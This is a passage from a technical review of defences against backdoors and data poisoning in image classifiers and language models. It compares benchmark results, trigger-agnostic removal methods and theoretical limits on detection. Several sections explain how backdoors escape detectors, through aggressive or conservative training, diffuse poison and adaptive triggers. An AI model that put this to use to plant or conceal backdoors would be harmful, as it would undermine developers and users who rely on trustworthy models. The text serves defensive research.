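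One possible explanation is that the ImageNet models had already learned ImageNet's classes before Meta-Sift selected any data. The vision transformer reached 91% on CIFAR-100, which is very hard to do without earlier training on a larger dataset, so at least some of the models probably started from pre-trained weights. If those weights came from clean ImageNet training, even a small clean subset would have kept accuracy high. A developer who trains a model from scratch on scraped data doesn't have such weights. Another possible explanation is that ImageNet-1K has more pictures per class, so a subset still contains enough examples.

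The ranking of the defences did not carry over from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K. Someone choosing from the CIFAR-100 results would have picked NAD or PDB and rejected Meta-Sift, which would have been the wrong choice on ImageNet-1K. Moving from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K is a much bigger change than moving to the rebuilt ImageNet test set, on which ordinary classifiers mostly kept their order. It is still a small change compared with moving from either dataset to a web scrape.

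### A consistency score, and what it hides

To summarise how much a defence's results vary between datasets, Abad and colleagues define a mean absolute difference score (MADS). An experiment here is one combination of settings, such as attack, model and poisoning rate, repeated on each dataset. For each experiment, they take the defence's ASR on every dataset and calculate the mean. The score is the average distance from that mean:

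MADS = [1 / (E × D)] × Σ |ASR(e, i) − mean ASR(e)|

where E is the number of experiments, D is the number of datasets, and the sum runs over every experiment e and dataset i. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 35%, the distances are 30, 15 and 45 points, and this experiment contributes 30 points to the average. A lower score means more consistent results.

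Consistent results are not necessarily good. A defence that damages every model so badly that none outputs the attacker's target has an ASR of zero on all datasets, which gives it a perfect score of zero. A defence that leaves the ASR at 95% on every dataset gets the same score. In the experiments, only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored close to zero. On ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace reduced clean accuracy to about 15% and I-BAU to about 2%, while PDB produced no results.

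A high score can also mislead, because an attack's success rate varies between datasets even without a defence. On the convolutional network ResNet-18 with no defence, AdvDoor succeeded 6% of the time on MNIST, 99% on CIFAR-100 and almost never on ImageNet-1K. A defence that did nothing would therefore score about 43 points here. The score would be more useful if it measured how far each defence reduced the ASR from its undefended level, and if it were always reported with clean accuracy.

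### Changing the amount of poison

Abad and colleagues conclude that defences become less robust as the poisoning rate rises. On CIFAR-100, the ASR after several defences climbs steeply. As the poisoning rate rises from 0.5% to 20%, the ASR goes from 67% to 99% with BadExpert and from 41% to 95% with Spectral Signatures.

But a higher poisoning rate usually makes the attack stronger too, so these figures need to be compared with the ASR when no defence is used. The paper gives that only as an average over all rates, about 74% across the five attacks. Averaged over the same rates, the ASR was 82% with BadExpert, 74% with Compatibility Clustering and 70% with Spectral Signatures. These defences therefore did little or nothing on average, and the ASR climbs with the poisoning rate mostly because the attacks get stronger.

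Meta-Sift's ASR rose from 8% at a 0.5% poisoning rate to 68% at 20%, much more steeply than BadExpert's. If BadExpert's figures roughly match the missing baseline, Meta-Sift stopped most of the attack at 0.5% and less than a third of it at 20%. That looks like a real loss of protection, although Meta-Sift's models were barely usable on CIFAR-100 at any poisoning rate.

With NAD and PDB, the average ASR fell from about 35% at a 1% poisoning rate to about 21% at 5%. This may only reflect a change in which attacks were averaged. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so Narcissus, a clean-label attack on one class, cannot exceed that rate and is left out of the averages above it. NAD and PDB did well against patches, so removing Narcissus would lower their average ASR even if they worked no better at the higher rates.

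Results can also vary by chance between runs of the same test. Abad and colleagues repeated one test ten times, using BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A good result from a single run may therefore be due to luck.

### Changing how hard the model trains on the poison

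A benchmark score can also depend on how thoroughly the model has learned the backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) studied this with detectors that inspect a trained text classifier and decide whether it contains a backdoor. The main results concern RoBERTa-Base, a small language model from 2019, so they are mainly of historical interest, but larger models showed a similar trend.

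Existing benchmarks build their backdoored models with ordinary training settings. For one of its detection competitions, the US research programme TrojAI produced 420 language models with 197 different trigger phrases, but all used poisoning rates between 1% and 10% and a narrow range of learning rates. Yan and colleagues compared three levels of training. Moderate training used a 3% poisoning rate and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. Conservative training stopped at the same point but used a 0.5% poisoning rate and half the moderate learning rate. Aggressive training used a 3% poisoning rate and five times the moderate learning rate, and continued for 200 passes through the data.

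The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each of three detectors caught, averaged over three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. Two of the detectors, DBS and PICCOLO, try to reconstruct the trigger. The third, a meta classifier, is trained on the weights of many example models to recognise backdoored ones. HSOL is a hate speech detection dataset, and SST-2 contains film reviews labelled as positive or negative.

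| Dataset and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL, DBS | 90 | 57 | 43 |
| HSOL, PICCOLO | 62 | 40 | 53 |
| HSOL, meta classifier | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| SST-2, DBS | 60 | 37 | 24 |
| SST-2, PICCOLO | 2 | 0 | 31 |
| SST-2, meta classifier | 50 | 73 | 33 |

Aggressive training cut the meta classifier's detection rate on HSOL from 100% to zero. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. However, PICCOLO caught almost a third of the aggressively trained models on SST-2, while missing nearly all the moderately trained ones. Even with the usual settings, PICCOLO's detection rate was 62% on one dataset and 2% on the other.

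The reasons differ between detectors. DBS and PICCOLO search for a string t that makes this loss small:

L = average of cross-entropy(M(x + t), target label)

M is the model, x + t is a clean input with t attached, and the average is over inputs outside the target class. Cross-entropy is low when the model confidently predicts the target label. The search adjusts t step by step to lower the loss, and a very low final value suggests that t is a trigger.

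In a case study with a sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and about 5.0 after conservative training, so a search could reach the trigger in the conservatively trained model and still not identify it. After aggressive training, the model responded to the exact trigger but not to similar strings, so the loss did not fall as the search approached the trigger. The meta classifier failed because aggressive training moved the weights far outside the range of the models it was trained on.

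Yan and colleagues considered an attacker who trains a model and publishes it. An attacker who only plants text on the web has some influence over the poisoning rate, but the developer sets the learning rate and the number of passes, without trying to keep them within the range a detection benchmark covers. The result therefore matters for scraped data too, although it doesn't show how often ordinary training falls outside that range.

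As early as 2020, *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* found that fine-pruning worked on a BadNets model with a sunglasses trigger but failed when the same model was trained with different settings. In the second model, clean images also activated the neurons that carried the backdoor, so pruning left those neurons in place.

### Newer detectors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that flag suspicious inputs to a language model. It measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a simple trigger, older detectors that look for unusual internal activations exceeded 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor well. In a harder test, two of them barely beat guessing, while the paper's new method was nearly perfect.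 All the older detectors got worse when the attacker trained the model to make its activations look normal.

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used a benchmark of more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean samples. Despite strong reported results, existing detectors failed on most pre-trained models, and serious weaknesses remained after the researchers improved them. The researchers then built a new detector based on how quickly training converges, and it did better than the existing ones.

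The best evidence that a score can carry over comes from *SpecGuard* (2026), which compares a language model's behaviour with that of a smaller model that drafts text for it. The smaller model may not have learned the backdoor, so their outputs tend to differ when the trigger appears. With a BadNets trigger, the AUROC was between 0.982 and 1.000 on three datasets. Detection also remained effective across fine-tuning methods, model families, model sizes and sampling settings.

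These tests varied nearly everything except the kind of trigger. They suggest that some detectors are robust to changes in data and training as long as the backdoor produces a sudden change in behaviour. SpecGuard runs while the model is in use, so it can respond only once someone enters the trigger, and it does not identify the poisoned training data.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), written by the programme's organisers and participants, calls redundancy (using several defences together) a critical insight. It concludes that detection and repair are still difficult enough to need further research.

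### Whether default settings are a fair test

A defender of the published scores could object that Abad and colleagues used default settings, which may suit small images but not large ones. The researchers concede that this probably made several defences look worse than they are, but they still consider defaults the only fair and realistic choice.

Other papers support the reply. *Trap and Replace* reports that I-BAU's default settings worked poorly on a different network architecture and had to be retuned. *BAN* (2024) reports that the defaults for FeatureRE, a method that reconstructs triggers, did not work even against BadNets. Another detector, Unicorn, flagged every model as backdoored when run with its defaults, including the clean ones.

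The Unicorn result also shows how default settings can make a defence look better than it is. Abad and colleagues ran Unicorn and other detectors with default settings, and they describe using Unicorn to identify ten poisoned models. A detector that flags every model would get a perfect score on those ten, so Unicorn's successes there mean little without a false positive rate on clean models.

Better settings would not help every defence. Wu and colleagues varied how strongly NAD makes the model imitate its fine-tuned copy. A strong setting badly reduced clean accuracy, and a weak one did not remove the Blended backdoor. A lack of tuning alone would also not explain why NAD left ImageNet-1K models at chance level while Meta-Sift did not, since both used their default settings.

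The larger difficulty for a developer is finding the right settings. Researchers can keep whichever settings give the lowest ASR, as BackdoorBench does for ANP, but a developer without the trigger cannot. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) argues that tuning on known poisoned models, as participants in some competitions could, amounts to a "supervised defense". It adds that anyone with models known to be clean may not need a defence, since they could use those models.

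*Pick your Poison* (2023) used a method that a real developer could apply without knowing the attacker's trigger. It used a small set of trusted images to plant its own BadNets backdoor in the suspect model, then chose the defence settings that worked best against that backdoor. Settings chosen this way would suit a patch trigger, but fixed-trigger benchmarks don't show whether they would also suit other kinds of poison.

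For developers with a scraped corpus, results from default settings are a better guide than tuned results, which overstate what they should expect. Experts could probably get better performance from these defences than the default results show.

### Planted poison in every test

In all these evaluations, as in the benchmarks they question, the researchers planted the poison and knew what it was. Abad and colleagues used only images, and their lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, still means more than 5,000 poisoned images in ImageNet-1K. In the language-model studies, even the unusual sentence structure that Yan and colleagues used as a trigger follows one rule in every poisoned sample.

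Failures in these repeated tests are more informative than successes. If a defence stops working when a tester moves the same patch from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1K, there is little reason to expect its CIFAR-100 score to hold on a web scrape, which differs from CIFAR-100 in many more ways. A defence that still works on ImageNet-1K has passed a harder test, but the poison in that test still contains a pattern for the defence to find.

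## Defences built from known triggers and tested on unseen ones

Some newer defences are designed to work even if the defender never learns the attacker's trigger. The defender plants their own triggers in the suspect model or its training data, then trains the model to respond normally to them. If the model handles all backdoors in a similar way, this training may also remove the attacker's backdoor. These defences provide the best evidence so far that success against known triggers carries over to unknown ones.

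A defence tested on an unseen trigger may still not have been tested on an unseen kind of poison. If a defender practises on the string "mn" and thereby removes a backdoor that responds to "cf", the second trigger was unseen, but both are short, rare strings. An unseen kind of poison would work in some other way, like the ordinary-looking answers that Draganov and colleagues used to make models favour the United Kingdom.

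### Overwriting the attacker's answer

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a defence called Locphylax on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tuned each model to judge whether film reviews were positive and to begin its answer with "Aha" when a trigger appeared. The trigger was the string "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" or a passage of Shakespeare.

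The defender, who knows none of this, first trains the model to answer "What can I say" whenever either of two new triggers appears, such as "Make life better" or a nonsense word. An extra term in the loss pulls the model's final-layer activations for these two triggers together. Lin and colleagues found that activations for inputs with the attacker's trigger moved to the same region, and the model tended to answer those inputs with "What can I say" instead of "Aha". The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when the two new triggers appear, which largely removes the response to the attacker's trigger too.

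The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the three triggers.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41 | 90 | 90 |
| NAD | 60 | 55 | 89 |
| PDB | 40 | 18 | 39 |
| Fine-Mixing | 19 | 27 | 9 |
| Locphylax | 6 | 3 | 4 |

Locphylax's average attack success rate across the models is 4.41%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 94% to 95%. The abstract reports an improvement of 28% to 69% over existing methods, but the average margin over Fine-Mixing, the best of them, is only 14 percentage points. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean pre-trained model, and someone training from scratch on a web scrape would not have such a model.

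Locphylax also worked when the attacker had poisoned the human feedback used in training or edited the model's weights, leaving an ASR between 0% and 8.25%, though the triggers in those tests were still inserted strings. When the trigger was a sentence structure, Locphylax left an ASR of 23% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0% to 7.5% for the three strings on the same model. That test also used a different dataset, so the kind of trigger may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

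### Merging the triggers during training

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, build the defence into fine-tuning. The developer adds four two-letter triggers to the suspect data, each in 1% of the samples and each followed by a meaningless series of words. The model therefore learns the attacker's backdoor and the developer's four together. The developer then takes 128 clean samples, few enough to check by hand, and trains the model further to minimise this loss:

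L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(P(y | x′) / P(y′ | x′))

Here x is an instruction, y is its correct answer, x′ is the same instruction with a planted trigger, and y′ is the meaningless answer. The cross-entropy term, CE, keeps the model answering ordinary instructions correctly. The function σ rises with the ratio inside it, so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the correct answer than the meaningless one when the trigger is present. The weight λ is 0.1.

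The attacks varied more than those in *Backdoor Collapse*. The attacker's cue was "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D film, a sentence structure, or the style in which the language model GPT-4o rewrites an instruction, and it made the model either insult the user or refuse to answer. Kim and Lee tested all eight combinations of cue and behaviour on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the ASR after the defence never exceeded 3.7%. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 84% to 96% before the defence, and fine-tuning on the 128 clean samples without planted triggers left it at 80% or more in six of the eight cases.

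The result for sentence structure is the strongest in these studies. The developer's known triggers were all two-letter strings, while the attacker's trigger was a sentence structure, and both clean fine-tuning and Fine-Mixing left an ASR of at least 80% on Llama-2-7B. The result for writing style is less impressive, because clean fine-tuning alone cut the ASR for insults on that model to 2%. Like the two-letter strings, both the sentence structure and the writing style are fixed patterns.

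Kim and Lee also tried an ordinary phrase, "As my personal assistant," at the start of the instruction. With the same defence settings, the ASR on Llama-2-7B fell from 84% to zero for insults and from 89% to 1.4% for refusals. People might well type this phrase, so it counts as an ordinary-content trigger. But every poisoned instruction in the test began with exactly these words, and a fifth of the 52,000 training samples were poisoned. Kim and Lee used that rate because most of their attacks on Qwen3-8B, one of the larger models, were noticeably weaker at 10%. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how the defence handles poison that makes up a tiny share of the data.

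The defence's success also depends on how many triggers the developer plants. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with insults as the target, a single planted trigger left the sentence-structure backdoor working 99% of the time. Two or four planted triggers reduced the ASR to below 2% for every attack, but six left it between 39% and 97%. For "cf", six raised the ASR from 7% without the defence to 79%. Kim and Lee suspect that too many planted triggers teach the model to respond strangely to anything unusual. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 77% with four triggers to 67% with six. That drop might warn a developer, but accuracy was nearly as low with one trigger, when three of the four attacks failed.

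To see why the method works, Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifts Llama-2-7B's final-layer activations before the last round of training. On average, 30% of the planted triggers' shift lay along the two main directions of the attacker's shift for insults, and 38% for refusals, compared with around 0.1% or less for random directions. However, when they replaced "cf" with an unplanted meaningless string, the overlap for insults was 47%, slightly more than the planted triggers' 43%. The rare strings may have only their oddness in common. By contrast, for sentence structure, the planted triggers overlapped with the attack more than a harmless paraphrase did.

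### Removing one backdoor and losing others

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing one backdoor from a model also removes others. They planted eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models through continued pretraining on web text, with about 500 poisoned samples for each backdoor. Each trigger was a different sequence of three rare words. The planted behaviours were switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing only in capitals or only in lower case, and producing one of two fixed sentences.

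For each backdoor in turn, they trained the model on about 20,000 new passages, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1% of them and leaving the rest of the text unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no effect on the attack success rate, so further training alone did not remove the backdoors.

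When Bouger and colleagues removed the other backdoors, the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived, with an average attack success rate near 100%. The target behaviour therefore affects whether a backdoor survives, even when all the triggers have the same form.

Bouger and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how each removal changes the model's activations. For removals i and j, they define a distance

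D(i, j) = Σ |d(i, c) − d(j, c)|

where d(i, c) is the average change that removal i makes in component c, and the sum runs over the model's components. To predict whether removing the German backdoor will also suppress the French one, they measure both changes on text containing the French trigger. When the distance fell below a threshold, the French backdoor's ASR dropped sharply, and the rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was 0.91. A defender could not use this to check for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires its trigger.

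The Gaperon models, a French-English family, provide a more realistic test. Their developers planted French and German backdoors during the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the later lower-case backdoor also weakened the two older ones. A real defender would have to work in this order, planting and removing a backdoor after the attacker's poison is already in the model. Bouger and colleagues propose this as a defence, although in most of their experiments they planted all the backdoors together.

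They also acknowledge that the model may partly be learning to ignore any group of three rare words. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the trigger for positive text with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This pair may have been a poor choice, because the French and sentiment backdoors had influenced each other only weakly before the change.

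A low ASR on the original trigger also does not prove that the backdoor is gone. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* makes this point for image classifiers.

This 2026 paper describes a search for alternative triggers, other patterns that activate the same backdoor. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 models to ignore an alternative trigger, yet the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blended. The three language-model studies measured ASR with the attacker's original trigger, so alternative triggers might still have worked.

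### Whether a little clean data is enough

In 2023, Lukas and Kerschbaum argued in *Pick your Poison* that data poisoning might be less threatening than researchers believed, because an attack has to avoid detection and survive repair. Adding more poison makes a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, five poisoned images gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 69%, and their detector did little better than guessing (an AUROC of 0.56). Twenty images raised the ASR to 99% and the AUROC to 0.80.

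Their repair method trains the model on trusted images, keeping its weights close to the original while pushing its internal representation of each class away from the old one. They tuned the settings on their own BadNets patch, then tested the method on six attacks, including blended pictures, reflections and warping. On CIFAR-10, training on 500 trusted images cut the ASR to 4% or less for all six, and accuracy fell by at most two points. On ImageNet, about 31,000 trusted images cut the ASR to 5% or less. Settings chosen for a patch therefore carried over to other image triggers.

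In the same paper, an adaptive attack that divided its trigger among the poisoned images kept an ASR of at least 35%, even when the defender had 5% clean data. With 1% clean data, the method could not repair most backdoors in CLIP, a much larger model that links images and text, although it could still detect them. Lukas and Kerschbaum left natural backdoors and poison without triggers for others to test.

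Later work has weakened the argument further. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* proves, for a simplified model of wide neural networks, that some poison can be effective yet undetectable by spectral methods. In language models, clean data alone has often failed to remove backdoors, as the fine-tuning results above show, and some backdoors also survive clean post-training. *Lethe* (2025) tries a stronger form of clean-data repair, merging the suspect model with one trained on a clean set. That set is less than 10% the size of the training data, but for a corpus of 100 million documents, even 1% would mean verifying a million documents.

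Kim and Lee's results restore some support for the original claim, since 128 clean samples were enough once they had also planted their own triggers. But they had to plant those triggers before the model learned the attacker's backdoor, and they tested the method only on fine-tuning data.

### How far "unseen" extends

The table shows what was new to the defence in each of the three language-model studies.

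| | Lin and colleagues | Kim and Lee | Bouger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger string | New | New | New |
| Kind of trigger | New in one test (sentence structure) | New in several tests (sentence, structure, style) | New in one test (emojis) |
| Target behaviour | New | New | New, but fixed sentences mostly survived |
| Stage at which the poison entered | Fine-tuning, human-feedback training or weight editing, before the defence | Fine-tuning, alongside the planted triggers | Continued pretraining; original pretraining for two Gaperon backdoors |
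| Ordinary-content trigger | No clear case | One phrase | None |
| Diffuse poisoning | None | None | None |

The Shakespeare passage in *Backdoor Collapse* also occurs on the web, but it would stand out in a film review. Whether a trigger is ordinary depends on the data around it, and none of these studies used a common phrase as the trigger in data that also contained many harmless uses of it, as a web corpus would.

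*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a backdoored CLIP model on examples with the trigger, treats the resulting change in weights as the backdoor's direction, and subtracts a multiple of it from the model. A direction learned on ImageNet also worked on models trained on two other datasets, but those models contained the same trigger. If the trigger is unknown, the defender must first reconstruct a substitute. *P2P* (2025) leaves the planted triggers in place and adds them to prompts, which restricts the model to answers the defender has chosen. *Plato's Form* (2026) learns what backdoors look like from pairs of clean and backdoored models, and reports better results than six other defences, including against backdoors it calls triggerless. Triggerless backdoors widen the range of attacks tested, but a backdoor without an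 inserted trigger is not necessarily diffuse poison.

The most general version so far is *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which draws triggers at random from a whole distribution. For each clean input x and sampled trigger t, it trains the model so that

f(x) ≈ f(x ⊕ t) and h(x) ≈ h(x ⊕ t)

where f is the model's output, h its internal representation, and x ⊕ t the input with the trigger applied. The defender no longer has to guess the exact string, but still has to choose a distribution that includes something like the attacker's trigger. This is hardest for ordinary content, because a model that ignored every common phrase would also ignore much of what its users wrote. And if diffuse poison has given a model a general bias, as in the main experiments by Draganov and colleagues, there is no trigger t for the defender to sample.

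## Theoretical results on what can be detected

Every defence described so far relies on an assumption about how poisoned data differs from ordinary data, such as that it contains a rare string or causes a shared shift in a model's activations. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs an assumption of this kind, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

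Here, a feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, written as a function φ, where φ(x) is 1 if input x has the property and 0 if it doesn't. "Contains cat ears" and "contains a red square" are both features. A model learns to use either one if it helps predict the training labels.

Pasting hats onto cats in ImageNet produced a dataset that could have arisen by accident. Hats already appear in a few ImageNet photographs, the labels were correct, and people do photograph cats in hats. Nobody planted the tennis ball or the deer antlers. To flag the hats but not the tennis ball, a detector would need information about which one was planted, and the data alone don't provide it.

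Statistical methods for finding corrupted samples assume a known form for the clean data, such as a bell curve. If people's heights follow a bell curve, a recorded height of four metres is suspect. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, let alone of the web.

### The assumptions behind existing defences

Outlier detectors such as Spectral Signatures assume that poisoned and clean samples are separated in a model's internal representation. A patch often separates them because every poisoned image contains it, but an adaptive attacker can remove the separation. Diffuse poison may also break the assumption, although its samples could still share a direction in the representation without sharing a visible marker.

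Neural Cleanse and similar methods make an assumption about the trigger, usually that it is small. A hat used as a trigger is large enough to violate that assumption and still looks natural.

Other defences, such as Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL, 2021), assume that poisoned samples do not help the model on clean data. A horse wrongly labelled "dog", for example, should not improve accuracy on ordinary pictures. Clean-label poison can violate this assumption, because a correctly labelled cat in a hat still helps a model to recognise cats.

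Certified voting schemes assume that each feature a model needs appears in more samples than an attacker can poison. They can then ignore anything rare, including the poison. An attacker can break this assumption by adding enough samples, but the assumption may also fail without an attacker, because many useful features are rare. For example, a dataset might contain only a few pictures of an unusual dog breed.

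### Proofs that no detector works in every case

Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a version of it. In their model, clean samples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from another distribution P_b. At a poisoning rate γ, the poisoned dataset comes from the mixture

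P₁ = γP_b + (1 − γ)P₀

A detector receives N samples and must decide whether they came from P₀ or P₁. Pichler and colleagues assume the detector knows P₀ exactly, which is far more than any developer knows. They also require the two distributions to overlap very little. The total variation distance between them, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, must be at least 1 − β for some small β.

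Even so, if there are infinitely many possible samples, every detector faces some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number of possible samples is finite but large, a detector that errs with probability at most α on every combination needs at least roughly

N ≈ √(β |X| ln(1/2α))

training samples, where |X| is the number of possible samples. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so |X| is 256³⁰⁷². With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the detector would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ pictures, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. Only for very small tables of data, such as a classic set of iris measurements, is the bound within reach.

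A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean pictures are drawn evenly from all possible pictures, while the attacker draws only from a secret 0.1% of them. Clean data could contain any of the poisoned pictures, so no single picture reveals the attack. The only clue is that exact repeats appear sooner when the pool is smaller, typically after about as many draws as the square root of the pool's size. A fixed-pattern trigger is much easier to find because every poisoned sample repeats the same patch. Diffuse poison is closer to this example, since each sample could plausibly be clean.

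The theorem shows that any detector fails in some cases, and an adaptive attacker can look for them. It does not show that finding poison in photographs is impossible, because real photographs are far from evenly spread over all combinations of pixels. In a small demonstration, Pichler and colleagues used a detector that views data points from one direction. An attacker who knew the direction altered about half of 150 points, flipping their labels, in a way that could not be seen from that direction. The detector's statistical test found nothing unusual (a p-value of 0.24), yet the poison changed how a classifier divided the two classes. Pichler and colleagues also connect backdoor detection to the more general task of recognising data that differ from the training data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a similar impossibility result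 for that task.

Limits on the attacker can make detection possible again. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a game in which the attacker alters a model and the defender must recognise the triggering input while the model is in use. If the attacker can choose the trigger, the original and altered models can swap roles, and the defender cannot know which one is the original. The tennis ball raises the same difficulty. But if the trigger is random and the attacker's method has to work for it anyway, a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed with a probability of

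1 − Θ(V × ε)

where ε is the share of inputs on which the two models differ, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible combination. Large neural networks are very flexible, so V is large and the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs. Christiano and colleagues also show, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some types of model no reasonably fast detector exists. Someone who poisons web data chooses the trigger, so even the favourable result may not apply.

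A better-known impossibility result is less relevant to scraped data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, again under cryptographic assumptions. For certain simple types of model, this holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the correct data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Someone who publishes web pages has no control over those numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

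These proofs rule out a detector that works on all data against all poisons. A detector may still succeed if an assumption it relies on happens to hold, and Pichler and colleagues cite published successes as evidence that such detectors exist. A developer with a scraped corpus therefore needs a detector whose assumptions are plausible for that corpus.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

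Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that they tie to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To make this precise, they first define the support of a feature φ as the training samples that have it:

Φ(S) = {(x, y) in S : φ(x) = 1}

S is the training set, x is an input and y is its label. If a backdoor's trigger is a red square, its support is the set of training pictures that contain the square.

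They then imagine training many models on random subsets of S. Let g(k) be the average output on a sample with the feature when the model's training subset contained exactly k other samples with it. The output here is the margin, meaning the model's score for the sample's label minus its highest score for any other label. The k-strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more sample with the feature helps the model on other samples that have it. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes little.

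If the dataset contains p poisoned samples and each random subset contains a share α of the dataset, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_φ(αp)

for some positive δ and every other feature φ with the same number of supporting samples. The argument for it is that a successful attack makes g(0) low and g(p) high, so the strength must be large somewhere in between. If a natural feature with equal support were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the attacker's. That is reasonable, but it means that the detector may flag something nobody planted, such as the repeated image that researchers found in CC3M, a web-crawled collection of captioned pictures.

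Khaddaj and colleagues built their detector by training 100,000 small models for each experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used these models to estimate how much training on each picture helps a model classify every other one, then searched for the groups of pictures that help each other most. Because an exact search would take too long, they ran an approximate one many times with different group sizes. They scored each picture by how often it appeared in the groups found and removed the highest-scoring 10% (20% in set-up 2).

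The table gives percent accuracy on test pictures with the trigger, after retraining on the remaining data. Set-ups 7 and 8 use a simpler version of the clean-label attack.

| Set-up and poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 20 | 31 | 86 | 85 |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 13 | 14 | 86 | 83 |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 50 | 78 | 86 | 84 |
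| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 11 | 13 | 85 | 84 |
| 5. Clean-label, 1.5% | 76 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| 6. Clean-label, 5% | 42 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| 7. Clean-label, simpler, 5% | 72 | 83 | 82 | 84 |
| 8. Clean-label, simpler, 10% | 52 | 72 | 71 | 85 |

The new detector worked in all eight set-ups and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. ISPL did slightly better in the first six but much worse in the last, where clean-label poison seems to have violated its assumption, as expected from the argument. All eight set-ups used planted triggers on CIFAR-10, and none used the hats.

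Set-up 2 also shows how the strongest-feature assumption can fail. The dataset contained 2,500 poisoned pictures, so a random half had about 1,250. With that many, the models had learned the trigger so well that one more picture made no difference, so the trigger's strength was close to zero even though the attack worked. Estimated strength separated poisoned from clean pictures with an AUROC of only 0.61 when the random subsets held 50% of the data, compared with 0.99 when they held 30%. Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the problem because they had the list of poisoned pictures, but a developer without that list would have no such warning that the subset size was wrong.

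### Whether diffuse poison would meet the assumption

The definition of a feature is broad enough to include diffuse poison, because "belongs to the poisoned set" is a yes-or-no property even if nobody can see it. Its strength, however, is likely to be low. Adding up the strengths from k = 0 to p − 1 gives the total rise in output, so

average strength = [g(p) − g(0)] / p

If the attacker spreads the same total effect over 5,000 samples instead of 50, the average strength falls to a hundredth of what it was. The assumption compares only features with equal support, but a feature shared by 5,000 ordinary samples, such as a topic or a writing style, could easily be stronger than the attacker's.

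The total rise may also be close to zero, because g measures how well the model does on the poisoned samples. When the trigger is a red square, a poisoned sample tests the backdoor directly, because it pairs a picture containing the square with the label "dog". In the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, a poisoned sample might be a correct temperature conversion, which a clean model would probably handle about as well. The bias towards the United Kingdom appeared only in answers to other questions, which a developer would not know to ask.

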